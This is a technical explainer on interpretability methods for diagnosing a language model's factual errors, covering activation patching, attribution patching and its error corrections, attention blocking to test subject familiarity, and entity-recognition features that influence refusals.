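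Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing the subject. They looked for signs of this in a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.58, and copy it. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that influence where these heads attend recovered the whole logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

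They recommend replacing the subject with a similar one, and using noise only if no similar subject has the same number of tokens. Using noise also requires choosing its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than in the original causal tracing work, the model can sometimes still complete the prompt correctly.

Different corruptions may point to different components even when an error has a single cause. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) from five Pythia models performing a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked different, yet in all but the smallest model a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Two lists of heads, one obtained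 with noise and the other with replacement, could likewise look different but share such a core.

### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence

The choice of score also affects the result. Probability is the most intuitive score, but the same change in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, and a probability of 15% to about 57%. A component that adds the same amount to the logit in both runs therefore looks far more important in the run where the token starts at 15%.

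On factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the last subject token looked more important when they measured effects by probability than by logit difference. They divided the total effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so which position seemed to matter more depended on the score.

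Probability can also miss a component that suppresses the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the correct name in the John and Mary task. After token replacement, the probability of that name was only 0.03 on average, which left it little room to fall. Restoring one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads, but logit difference did detect that head. This matters for factual errors because the right answer often has a low probability to begin with, and a head that suppresses it is one possible cause of the error.

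Logit difference is therefore a better default. It also cancels out anything that raises both answers equally, such as a head that favours city names in general. But it can also rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell. Suppose Honolulu has a logit of 15 and Chicago has 17. A patch that raises Honolulu to 18 and a patch that lowers Chicago to 14 both change the score from −2 to +1. Only the first has made the model better at producing Honolulu. The second may have just damaged the run, and the model might now answer with a third city. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately, especially because a failed or corrupted run tends to give the wrong answer a high probability, which any damage would reduce.

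KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the reference run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

This score is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, so it can show when a patch has produced a third answer. It suits references that should lead to the same next token. It can mislead with a paraphrase, because one wording may call for "Honolulu" next and another for "in", and that difference raises the score even though it isn't part of the error.

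Counting how often the answer flips, as Akarlar and Pham and colleagues did, comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but it hides partial effects. Three heads that each move the score a third of the way to a flip would all look irrelevant. It would also make a small change in the score look decisive when the model was already close to switching answers.

Researchers who use the recovered share of the effect often filter their prompts first. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, kept only pairs in which the clean run favoured the right answer and scored at least 0.5 higher than the corrupted run. Such filtering makes the shares more stable, but it removes the errors that have no good reference run.

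### Answers that share a first token or span several

A logit difference at the next token can only separate two answers that begin with different tokens. If the right answer is "San Diego" and the model answers "San Francisco", both may begin with the token "San", and the difference is zero whatever the experimenter patches. Yu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was a prefix of the true answer, which would hide this error. A simple remedy is to add "San" to the prompt and compare "Diego" with "Francisco". Pham and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every answer about their invented people a unique first token, and by comparing complete answers for the real facts.

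Another solution is to score the whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for numbers that models read from charts. The experimenter feeds the model each candidate answer $a$ token by token after the prompt $x$, and adds up the log-probabilities:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

The score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one then replaces the logit difference. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes this kind of joint score from separate scores for each token, which show more precisely which part of the answer a component affects.

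Adding log-probabilities penalizes long answers. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of "New York City" probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and gives the single token "Chicago" 0.25. The product for New York City is 0.243, so Chicago scores slightly higher. Gekhman and colleagues also tested averaging the log-probabilities over the answer's length, which would put New York City far ahead here because its last two tokens are so probable. If the two scores rank the answers differently, the comparison depends on answer length, and it is safer to measure at the first token where the answers differ.

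Multiple-choice prompts remove the length problem but change the task. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) listed the possible answers in the prompt for its patching experiments, so that the next token would clearly separate them. The model then only has to recognize the answer, which can be much easier than recalling it. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled with questions that reversed the direction of a fact, but did no worse on these than on direct questions when given a list of answers. An error may therefore disappear when the prompt lists the options.

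Attribution patching also requires a score with a usable gradient, such as a logit difference or a summed log-probability. A count of flipped answers doesn't have one.

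## Screening every component with attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component without a separate run for each one. It multiplies the answer score's sensitivity to each activation by the amount the patch would change that activation. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous experiments to test.

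### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Let $a$ be a component's output in the failed run and $a^{\text{ref}}$ its output in the reference run. Patching shifts the output by $\delta = a^{\text{ref}} - a$. If we write the answer score $S$ as a function of this one output, the exact indirect effect is

$$\text{IE} = S(a + \delta) - S(a)$$

A smooth function looks like a straight line if we zoom in far enough. For a small shift, we can therefore replace $S(a+\delta)$ with $S(a) + \nabla S(a) \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla S(a)$ lists how fast the score changes with each number in $a$. The two $S(a)$ terms cancel, which leaves

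$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla S(a) \cdot (a^{\text{ref}} - a)$$

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, because that is where the shift starts.

Attribution patching takes little compute because one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The method also needs one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) on each of the two prompts. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many components there are. Exact patching of GPT-2 XL's heads on a ten-token prompt takes 12,000 runs, or about 3,000 times as much compute. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving for a 100-token prompt. Exact patching can be impractical for single neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion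 combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and a head's estimate is the sum of its estimates at each position. This follows from the formula, but the actual effects in the model may not add up this way, because two heads may matter only in combination.

### The steps

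For the Obama error, with a successful rewording as the reference, the procedure is:

1. Run the reference prompt and save the output of every component to be screened.
2. Run the failed prompt, save the same outputs, and compute the answer score.
3. Run a backward pass from that score and save the gradient for each of those outputs. Training code normally keeps gradients only for the model's weights, so the experimenter has to request these separately.
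4. For each component, subtract the failed output from the reference output, multiply the result by the gradient number by number, and add up the products.
5. Sort the components by the absolute size of their estimates, and patch those at the top exactly.

A positive estimate suggests that the reference output would move the answer towards Honolulu. If the reference is a paraphrase, you may be able to screen only the last token, because the other words may not line up.

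Some smooth scores don't work. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that KL divergence fails if the experimenter measures it against the same run that receives the patch. The divergence then starts at zero, its minimum, where the gradient is also zero, so every component gets an estimate of zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs a single number, which is 0 in the failed run and 2 in the reference run, and that the answer score depends on it as

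$$S(a) = a - \frac{a^2}{4}$$

The slope is $1 - a/2$, which is 1 at $a = 0$, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1 × 2 = 2. The exact effect is $S(2) - S(0) = 1$. The estimate is double the exact effect because it applies the slope at $a = 0$ to the whole change, but the slope falls as $a$ increases.

The second derivative measures how the slope changes, and here it is −1/2. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is

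$$\frac{1}{2} \times \left(-\frac{1}{2}\right) \times 2^2 = -1$$

Adding the second-order term of −1 to the estimate of 2 gives 1, the exact effect. The correction is exact only because this score has no higher-order terms. The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate, which is 0.5 here. A higher value means a less reliable estimate. With a shift of 4 instead of 2, the estimate would be 4, the exact effect 0 and the reliability score 1.

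The direction of the patch matters too. If we start at $a = 2$ and patch in 0, the slope at the starting point is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the exact effect is −1. A ranking would put this component at the bottom, so nobody would check it.

Syed and colleagues found curves like this in a real network. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they estimated the effects of edges, which are the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the outliers they examined, the score flattened out along the way, as in the example. Although the estimates were poor, ranking edges by them recovered known circuits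 about as well as a much slower method that used exact patching. This was an early result on a very small model.

### Saturation, cancellation and the proposed remedies

Underestimating a component's importance is more harmful than overestimating it. One run of exact patching will expose an overestimate, but only components that look important get that check. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives, where an important component looks unimportant.

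One source of error in attribution patching is saturated attention. A head computes its raw attention scores by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it could read. Suppose that in the failed run, a head at the last token puts nearly all its weight on "city", while in the reference run it attends to "Obama". A tiny change to the failed query hardly changes the weights, so the gradient with respect to the query is close to zero. Inserting the whole reference query could still redirect the head to "Obama". Attribution patching would then miss a fault that could explain the failed selection.

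Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what follows:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{query}} = \nabla S(w) \cdot (w^{\text{patched}} - w)$$

Here $w$ is the head's vector of attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The researchers tested it on Pythia 12B with a factual prompt pair in which the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. Among the attention components, this change accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary attribution patching. It applies only to the queries and keys themselves, so the gradient for an earlier component that works by changing a query still passes through the flat part of the softmax.

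The other cause is cancellation, which can happen when a component raises the score directly but lowers it through a later component. Suppose the direct effect is +3 and the indirect effect is −2.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 20%, giving −3, the estimated total is zero.

To deal with this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This breaks up the cancellation in at least some of the repetitions. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the result no longer shows whether a component favoured Honolulu or Chicago. Kramár and colleagues found that this step helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. They recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs, as when diagnosing one error.

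Integrated gradients address flat regions in a different way, by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the worked example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, which gives the exact effect of 1 in either direction, apart from the sign. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to edges in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the input embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and average the gradients:

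$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v S\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the prompt that receives the patch and the prompt that supplies it, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ in the two runs, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the input of component $v$. They used five steps, so the method takes roughly five times as much compute as the basic version. It also works with KL divergence, since the gradient isn't zero at the blended inputs.

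One of their six tests on GPT-2 small was the factual task of completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The researchers built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, corrupted all the other edges and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On this task, EAP-IG circuits kept at least 20 percentage points more of the performance than circuits from the basic method, at every circuit size. Across the six tasks, EAP-IG scores also correlated better with exact patching, always above 0.8. But the estimates weren't consistently closer to the exact effects, so EAP-IG is better suited to choosing a set of edges than to measuring any one edge's effect. All components also change together as the inputs blend, so each score includes some interaction with the others.

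Relevance patching, the method of *RelP* (2025), keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. The coefficients depend on the activations as well as the local derivatives.

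The accuracy of attribution patching depends as much on the size of the component as on the choice of method. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found good agreement with exact patching for head outputs, but poor agreement for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. Later measurements on Pythia 410M fit this pattern, with a median relative error of 4% for attention heads and 45% for the residual stream. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the median relative error was 46% for the output of a whole MLP layer. Such errors are a problem for studying factual recall, because enrichment takes place mainly in MLP layers. But there are few enough whole layers to patch exactly. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of the 48 MLP layers at all ten positions takes 480 runs.

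### How large the errors are on factual prompts

Those later measurements come from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Kramár and colleagues had mainly asked whether attribution patching finds the most important components, and did not test how close the estimated effects were to the exact ones. Zhang and Wang measured that gap and derived a formula for it:

$$\text{IE} - \widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

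$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's output. The first term was −1 in the worked example. The remainder $\Phi$ depends on how quickly the curvature changes along the path, and the constant $L_3$ bounds that rate. Doubling the shift multiplies the first term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network outside the component being patched. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They argue that this is why fixes for a single local nonlinearity, including those in AtP\*, can remove only part of the error. On the heads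 of Pythia 410M, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their own correction reduced it to 1.0%.

Their procedure has three stages, which they call screen, flag and fix. Attribution patching first screens every component. The experimenter then flags the estimates that have a high reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\widehat{\text{IE}}|}$$

and fixes only those by adding the second-order term. A full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. To get it, the experimenter computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result again. This Hessian-vector product takes one more backward pass. If the shift is too large for a single correction, the experimenter can divide it into $K$ steps and correct each one, which lowers the limit on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

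For example, one head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names in the John and Mary task, known as indirect-object identification. Its exact effect of 0.765 was the seventh largest among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

The flags are less dependable than this example suggests. On Pythia 410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the flagged estimates were not that far off. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the possible improvement for 28% of the compute. In a broader test at 0.3, the same method lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%, depending on the model.

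For factual errors, the most important result is how accurately the largest effects were estimated. Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of the exact effects. If the exact effects run from −1 to 3, for example, an error of 50% means these five estimates are off by 2 on average.

| Model | Factual prompts: uncorrected | Factual prompts: five-step correction | Indirect object: uncorrected | Indirect object: five-step correction |
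|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 69% | 64% | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 15% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 57% | not tested | not tested |

On factual prompts, the error was 42% to 69%, compared with 15% to 22% on indirect-object identification. The five-step correction removed most of the error on indirect-object identification in every model except Pythia, but left 32% to 64% on factual prompts. A typical head still had a small error on factual prompts, with medians of 4% to 7%, but the few heads that an investigator would most want to identify had large errors.

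Attribution patching also ranked heads less accurately on factual prompts. Its five highest-ranked heads included, on average, only 31% to 47% of the true top five in the three models for which Zhang and Wang give this figure, compared with 78% to 88% on indirect-object identification. An experimenter who patches only the five highest-ranked heads after a factual error could easily miss most of the heads that matter.

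It isn't clear why the correction helps so little here. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients separately for each head, a method that should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. In the three smaller models, its error with ten steps was within about half a percentage point of the five-step correction's error. The score may change so abruptly along the path that both methods need many more steps, or the estimates and the exact measurements may differ for a reason unrelated to curvature.

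The way they corrupted the factual prompts may also have contributed. They replaced the token at position 3, whatever it was, with a random vocabulary token. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", this might damage the name or put a nonsense word after it. The name task swapped one name for another, a natural change, so the two tests differed in both task and corruption. In a separate check, Zhang and Wang swapped one real subject for another in 49 prompts. Their single-step correction lowered the mean absolute error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia 410M. That is encouraging, but we still don't know the error for the top five heads when the corruption is realistic.

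### Correcting many estimates with a few exact measurements

In October 2026, the same two researchers and a colleague tried to learn the errors instead of calculating them, using a method called Guided-AP (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Each exact measurement also reveals how wrong the corresponding estimate was. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, one measurement can improve many of them.

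On a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP makes exact measurements of 64 neurons in a layer, chosen to represent the full range of estimates, and takes the median of their errors. It adds this median to every estimate it hasn't checked, then makes another 192 exact measurements, on the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because adding the median error from only the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

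When applied to many prompts, the method relies on each component's errors being similar from one prompt to the next. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, averaged each measured head's errors, and added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new prompts.

The second approach produced the larger gain. On factual completion, it cut the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3 8B and 79% in Qwen2.5 7B, without exact measurements on the new prompts. On single prompts, Guided-AP cut the error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% across three tasks, with the largest reduction on factual completion. In two larger Qwen3 models, the reductions on factual completion were 12% and 18%.

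The 75% to 79% is relative to uncorrected attribution patching, while the 17% to 26% is relative to spending the same computing time on exact checks of the largest estimates. In a smaller comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the single-prompt method lowered the error by about a third to a half relative to uncorrected estimates, so there is still a gap between the two settings, but it is smaller than it first appears.

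A diagnosis of one error needs accuracy on one prompt. An average over many factual prompts can show which heads usually help the model recall birthplaces. It can't show what those heads did when the model placed Obama in Chicago. Suppose a head raises the right answer by 1 on average but lowers it by 2 in the failed run. The average could be exactly right and still point away from the fault. A correction learned from other prompts also assumes that the errors recur, and a prompt on which recall failed may be unusual in just this respect. Even between ordinary prompts, the learned corrections sometimes failed to transfer: on indirect-object identification in Qwen2.5 7B, they increased the error of the average effects by 52%. (Estimates can also change when the experimenter draws a different sample of prompts, which is a separate problem.)

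The absolute errors in these experiments were small. On factual prompts, the uncorrected estimates for the neurons of Gemma 2 9B were wrong by 1.8% of the total effect, whereas Zhang and Wang had found a top-five error of 61% in the same model. The two studies used different components, scores, corruptions and error measures, so the figures don't contradict each other. But they suggest that an experimenter can't assume a standard margin of error for factual prompts and should measure it for the prompt being studied.

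### When to measure exactly

Exact patching is often fast enough to use when investigating a single error. Zhang and colleagues took 53 seconds per factual prompt to patch all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma 2 9B on one GPU. At a similar rate, patching all 672 of the model's attention heads at ten positions would take about half a minute.

Measuring a component's effect exactly can also be faster than correcting its estimate. In Qwen3 8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact checks, partly because the checks ran in batches and the products didn't. The reliability score needs the same product, so finding out whether an estimate is trustworthy may take longer than replacing it. Zhang and Wang describe a much faster method that gets the second-order terms for all components from a single joint product, but this product also includes interactions between components that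 change together. With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3 8B included, these interactions were typically about 77 times as large as a head's own curvature, so the joint product is a poor guide to what happens when only one component changes.

A sensible rule for diagnosing one wrong answer is therefore:

1. If the set of components is small, such as whole layers or all heads at the last token, skip the screening and patch everything exactly.
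2. If the set is too large for that, screen it and patch far more of the top-ranked components than are likely to matter. Someone who expects about five important heads might check the top 50.
3. Re-measure any component with a reliability score of 0.3 or more, if the scores are available. Include queries and keys in heads whose attention is almost entirely on one token, even if their estimates are close to zero.
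4. Patch a random sample of the remaining components to see what the screening missed. Kramár and colleagues do this by patching random subsets and comparing those that include a given component with those that don't. If effects roughly add up, this gives an upper limit on the size of any effect still hidden among the unchecked components.
5. Measure exactly every component that the diagnosis will name. Do the same before concluding that a component played no part, because a low estimate may only mean that the gradient was flat.

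## Testing whether the subject is unfamiliar to the model

Screening and patching can identify the components that affect a wrong answer, but they don't show whether the model had learned anything about the subject. If the training text contained nothing about Brenda Johnston, "Portland" must have come from the rest of the sentence and whatever her name suggests. The most direct test is to stop the model from reading her name and measure how much its prediction changes.

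### Blocking attention to the subject

The experimenter runs the failed prompt twice, first normally and then with every token after the name blocked from attending to any token of the name, in all layers. The block also prevents information about the name from reaching the answer indirectly through later words such as "born". If both runs give almost the same next-token probabilities, the answer hardly depended on who the sentence was about.

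Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence turns the difference between the two runs into a single number. It uses KL divergence to compare each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution from the normal run and $Q$ is the one from the blocked run. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has nonzero probability in both. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the result.

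Suppose Portland and Seattle are the only possible answers. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 normally, and 0.5 each when its access to the name is blocked. The average distribution is 0.7 and 0.3, the two KL terms are 0.168 and 0.126, and the JS divergence is their mean, 0.147. If the normal probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the same blocked result would give a divergence of 0.007, about a twentieth as much.

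The size of the shift depends partly on how confident the model was initially. It also doesn't show which answer became more likely, so it helps to report the probabilities of the right and wrong answers as well.

### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues used this test to sort errors into two kinds. They tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured the JS divergence. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

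| Category | LLaMA answers | Mistral answers | Share among least-viewed subjects (LLaMA) | Share among most-viewed subjects (LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 1,284 | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 7,655 | 94% | 34% |

By this rule, 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated errors. The last two columns group the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views, which the researchers used as a stand-in for how often each person appeared in the training text. Associated errors were mostly about well-known people, as were correct answers.

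But unassociated errors were also common for the most-viewed subjects, making up 34 of every 48 errors, or about 71%. A model's training data may include a lot about an actor but not her mother's name. An unassociated error is therefore evidence that the answer didn't draw on the subject, but it doesn't establish that the subject was unfamiliar to the model.

The researchers also intervened layer by layer, corrupting the activations at the subject's tokens, blocking the last token's attention to the subject over five layers at a time, and corrupting the activations at the last token. The same layers mattered for correct answers and associated errors. The interventions changed the output much less for unassociated errors.

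In LLaMA, the average norm (length) of the subject vectors was about the same for associated errors and correct answers, but around 5% smaller for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. Cheang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model encodes these subjects more weakly, which would fit a failure of enrichment. The last-token vectors of unassociated errors also remained more alike. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the other two groups, as we would expect if the wording of the question influenced them more than the name did.

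These differences make unassociated errors easier for a classifier to detect than associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained classifiers on the subject's activations, the attention weights or the last token's activations. They also tried the answer's probability and the subject's page views, each on its own. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. For LLaMA, the scores were 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. For Mistral, they were 0.81 to 0.92 and 0.46 to 0.63. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave similar results, about 0.84 and 0.62.

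Refusal training produced the same divide. LLaMA was trained to refuse 1,000 questions with unassociated errors and to leave 1,000 correct answers unchanged. It then refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on new questions it had previously answered correctly. A second model, trained to refuse associated errors instead, refused only 33% of new questions with such errors.

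### How much the labels build in

The threshold is the average shift of the correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it unless they all shifted equally. For example, if five correct answers have shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.4. An error with a shift of 0.3 counts as unassociated, but the correct answers with shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 still count as factual associations because the rule sorts only the wrong answers. Some correct answers below the threshold may be lucky guesses. If the threshold were instead the shift that 90% of correct answers exceed, some of the 7,381 unassociated errors would probably be classified as associated.

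The other difficulty is that attention blocking is used both to assign the labels and to produce some of the findings. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the other two layerwise interventions as independent support. But the intervention at the subject's tokens is not fully independent, because MLP layers don't move information between positions. Corrupting the name can therefore affect the answer only through attention, which is the route the labels measure.

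The labels may also explain some of the gap in detection scores. By definition, associated errors depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so any detector that responds to this dependence will catch unassociated errors and miss associated ones. A stricter comparison would pair each error with a correct answer that has the same shift and test whether a classifier can still tell them apart. The page views are better evidence because they come from outside the model. In practice, a detector that works well on one group of errors can still be close to useless on another.

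Explaining a single error doesn't require a global threshold. The experimenter can measure the shift for some well-known subjects that the model answers correctly about, and for some invented names. Each question should use the same relation, because blocking a name may typically affect a question about a birthday differently from one about a birthplace. If Brenda Johnston's shift looks like those of the invented names, the model probably recalled little or nothing about her when it answered.

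Even a well-calibrated result has more than one explanation. A small shift could mean that the subject is unfamiliar, that the model has learned about the person but not this one fact, or that the attention heads failed to retrieve a fact that was there. A large shift doesn't prove familiarity either. A model that has never encountered "Giuseppe Bianchi" may answer "Rome" because the name sounds Italian, and blocking the name would remove that clue. To check, the experimenter can substitute another invented Italian name. If the model still answers "Rome", it was probably relying on the name sounding Italian rather than on information about the person.

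A simpler check is to ask the model other questions about the same subject. If it correctly gives Brenda Johnston's profession, employer and nationality, she is familiar to the model, even though it got her birthplace wrong.

### Entity recognition and weak extraction

Models also seem to have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is active on only some inputs, and those inputs often have something recognizable in common.

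The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The difference is the latent's separation score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

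For example, a latent that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. The best scores in Gemma 2 2B appeared from about layer 9 of 26. To find general signals, the team ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four types of subject and chose the highest. One of these was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine", but not on "LeBron James" or "Yellow Submarine".

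To see how these signals relate to recall, they copied activations from prompts about known subjects into prompts about unknown ones. Copying the right activations moved the answer towards the known subject's attribute. The important sites were the last token of the name in earlier layers and extraction heads in later layers, as in the three-step account. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more strongly to the name for known subjects.

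The next experiment tested whether recognition influences this attention. The team added a latent's direction $d$ to the residual stream at the last token of the name:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the extraction heads attend less to the name, even for subjects the model knew, while adding the known-entity direction made them attend more. The effect was subtler in the 9B model. Adding a random direction of the same size as a control helps rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect.

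An unfamiliar subject could make a working extraction head look broken. If screening shows that a head normally useful for birthplaces contributed nothing for Brenda Johnston, the reason could be that the model has little or no stored information about her. The head would then have no birthplace to move, and it might also attend less to her name. In that case, weak extraction is a consequence of the unfamiliar subject rather than a separate cause of the wrong answer.

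A patch can help separate the two. In the failed run, the experimenter replaces the vector at the last token of the name with the one for a well-known person. If the head now attends to the name and the model gives that person's birthplace, the head works for this question and the fault probably lies earlier. Like the Bruno Mars patch, this can't show whether the model had stored anything about the original subject. If the head still fails, an unfamiliar subject can't be the whole explanation.

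### Not knowing and answering anyway

An unfamiliar subject explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. A fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves little room to decline. Developers train chat models to decline some questions, however, so a chat model's error may also involve a failure to decline.

Ferrando and colleagues found that the same latents affect refusals. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write in that direction made refusals much rarer. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have reused an existing recognition signal. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these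 experiments show the effect of a large intervention rather than how much the signal normally contributes.

Experiments in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how such a signal might control refusals. When the model completes a sentence about the sport played by "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it writes "pickleball", but in a chat it declines to answer. "Can't answer" features appear to be active by default in chat prompts, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

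The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. This looks like an unfamiliar fact about a familiar subject, but that explanation is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

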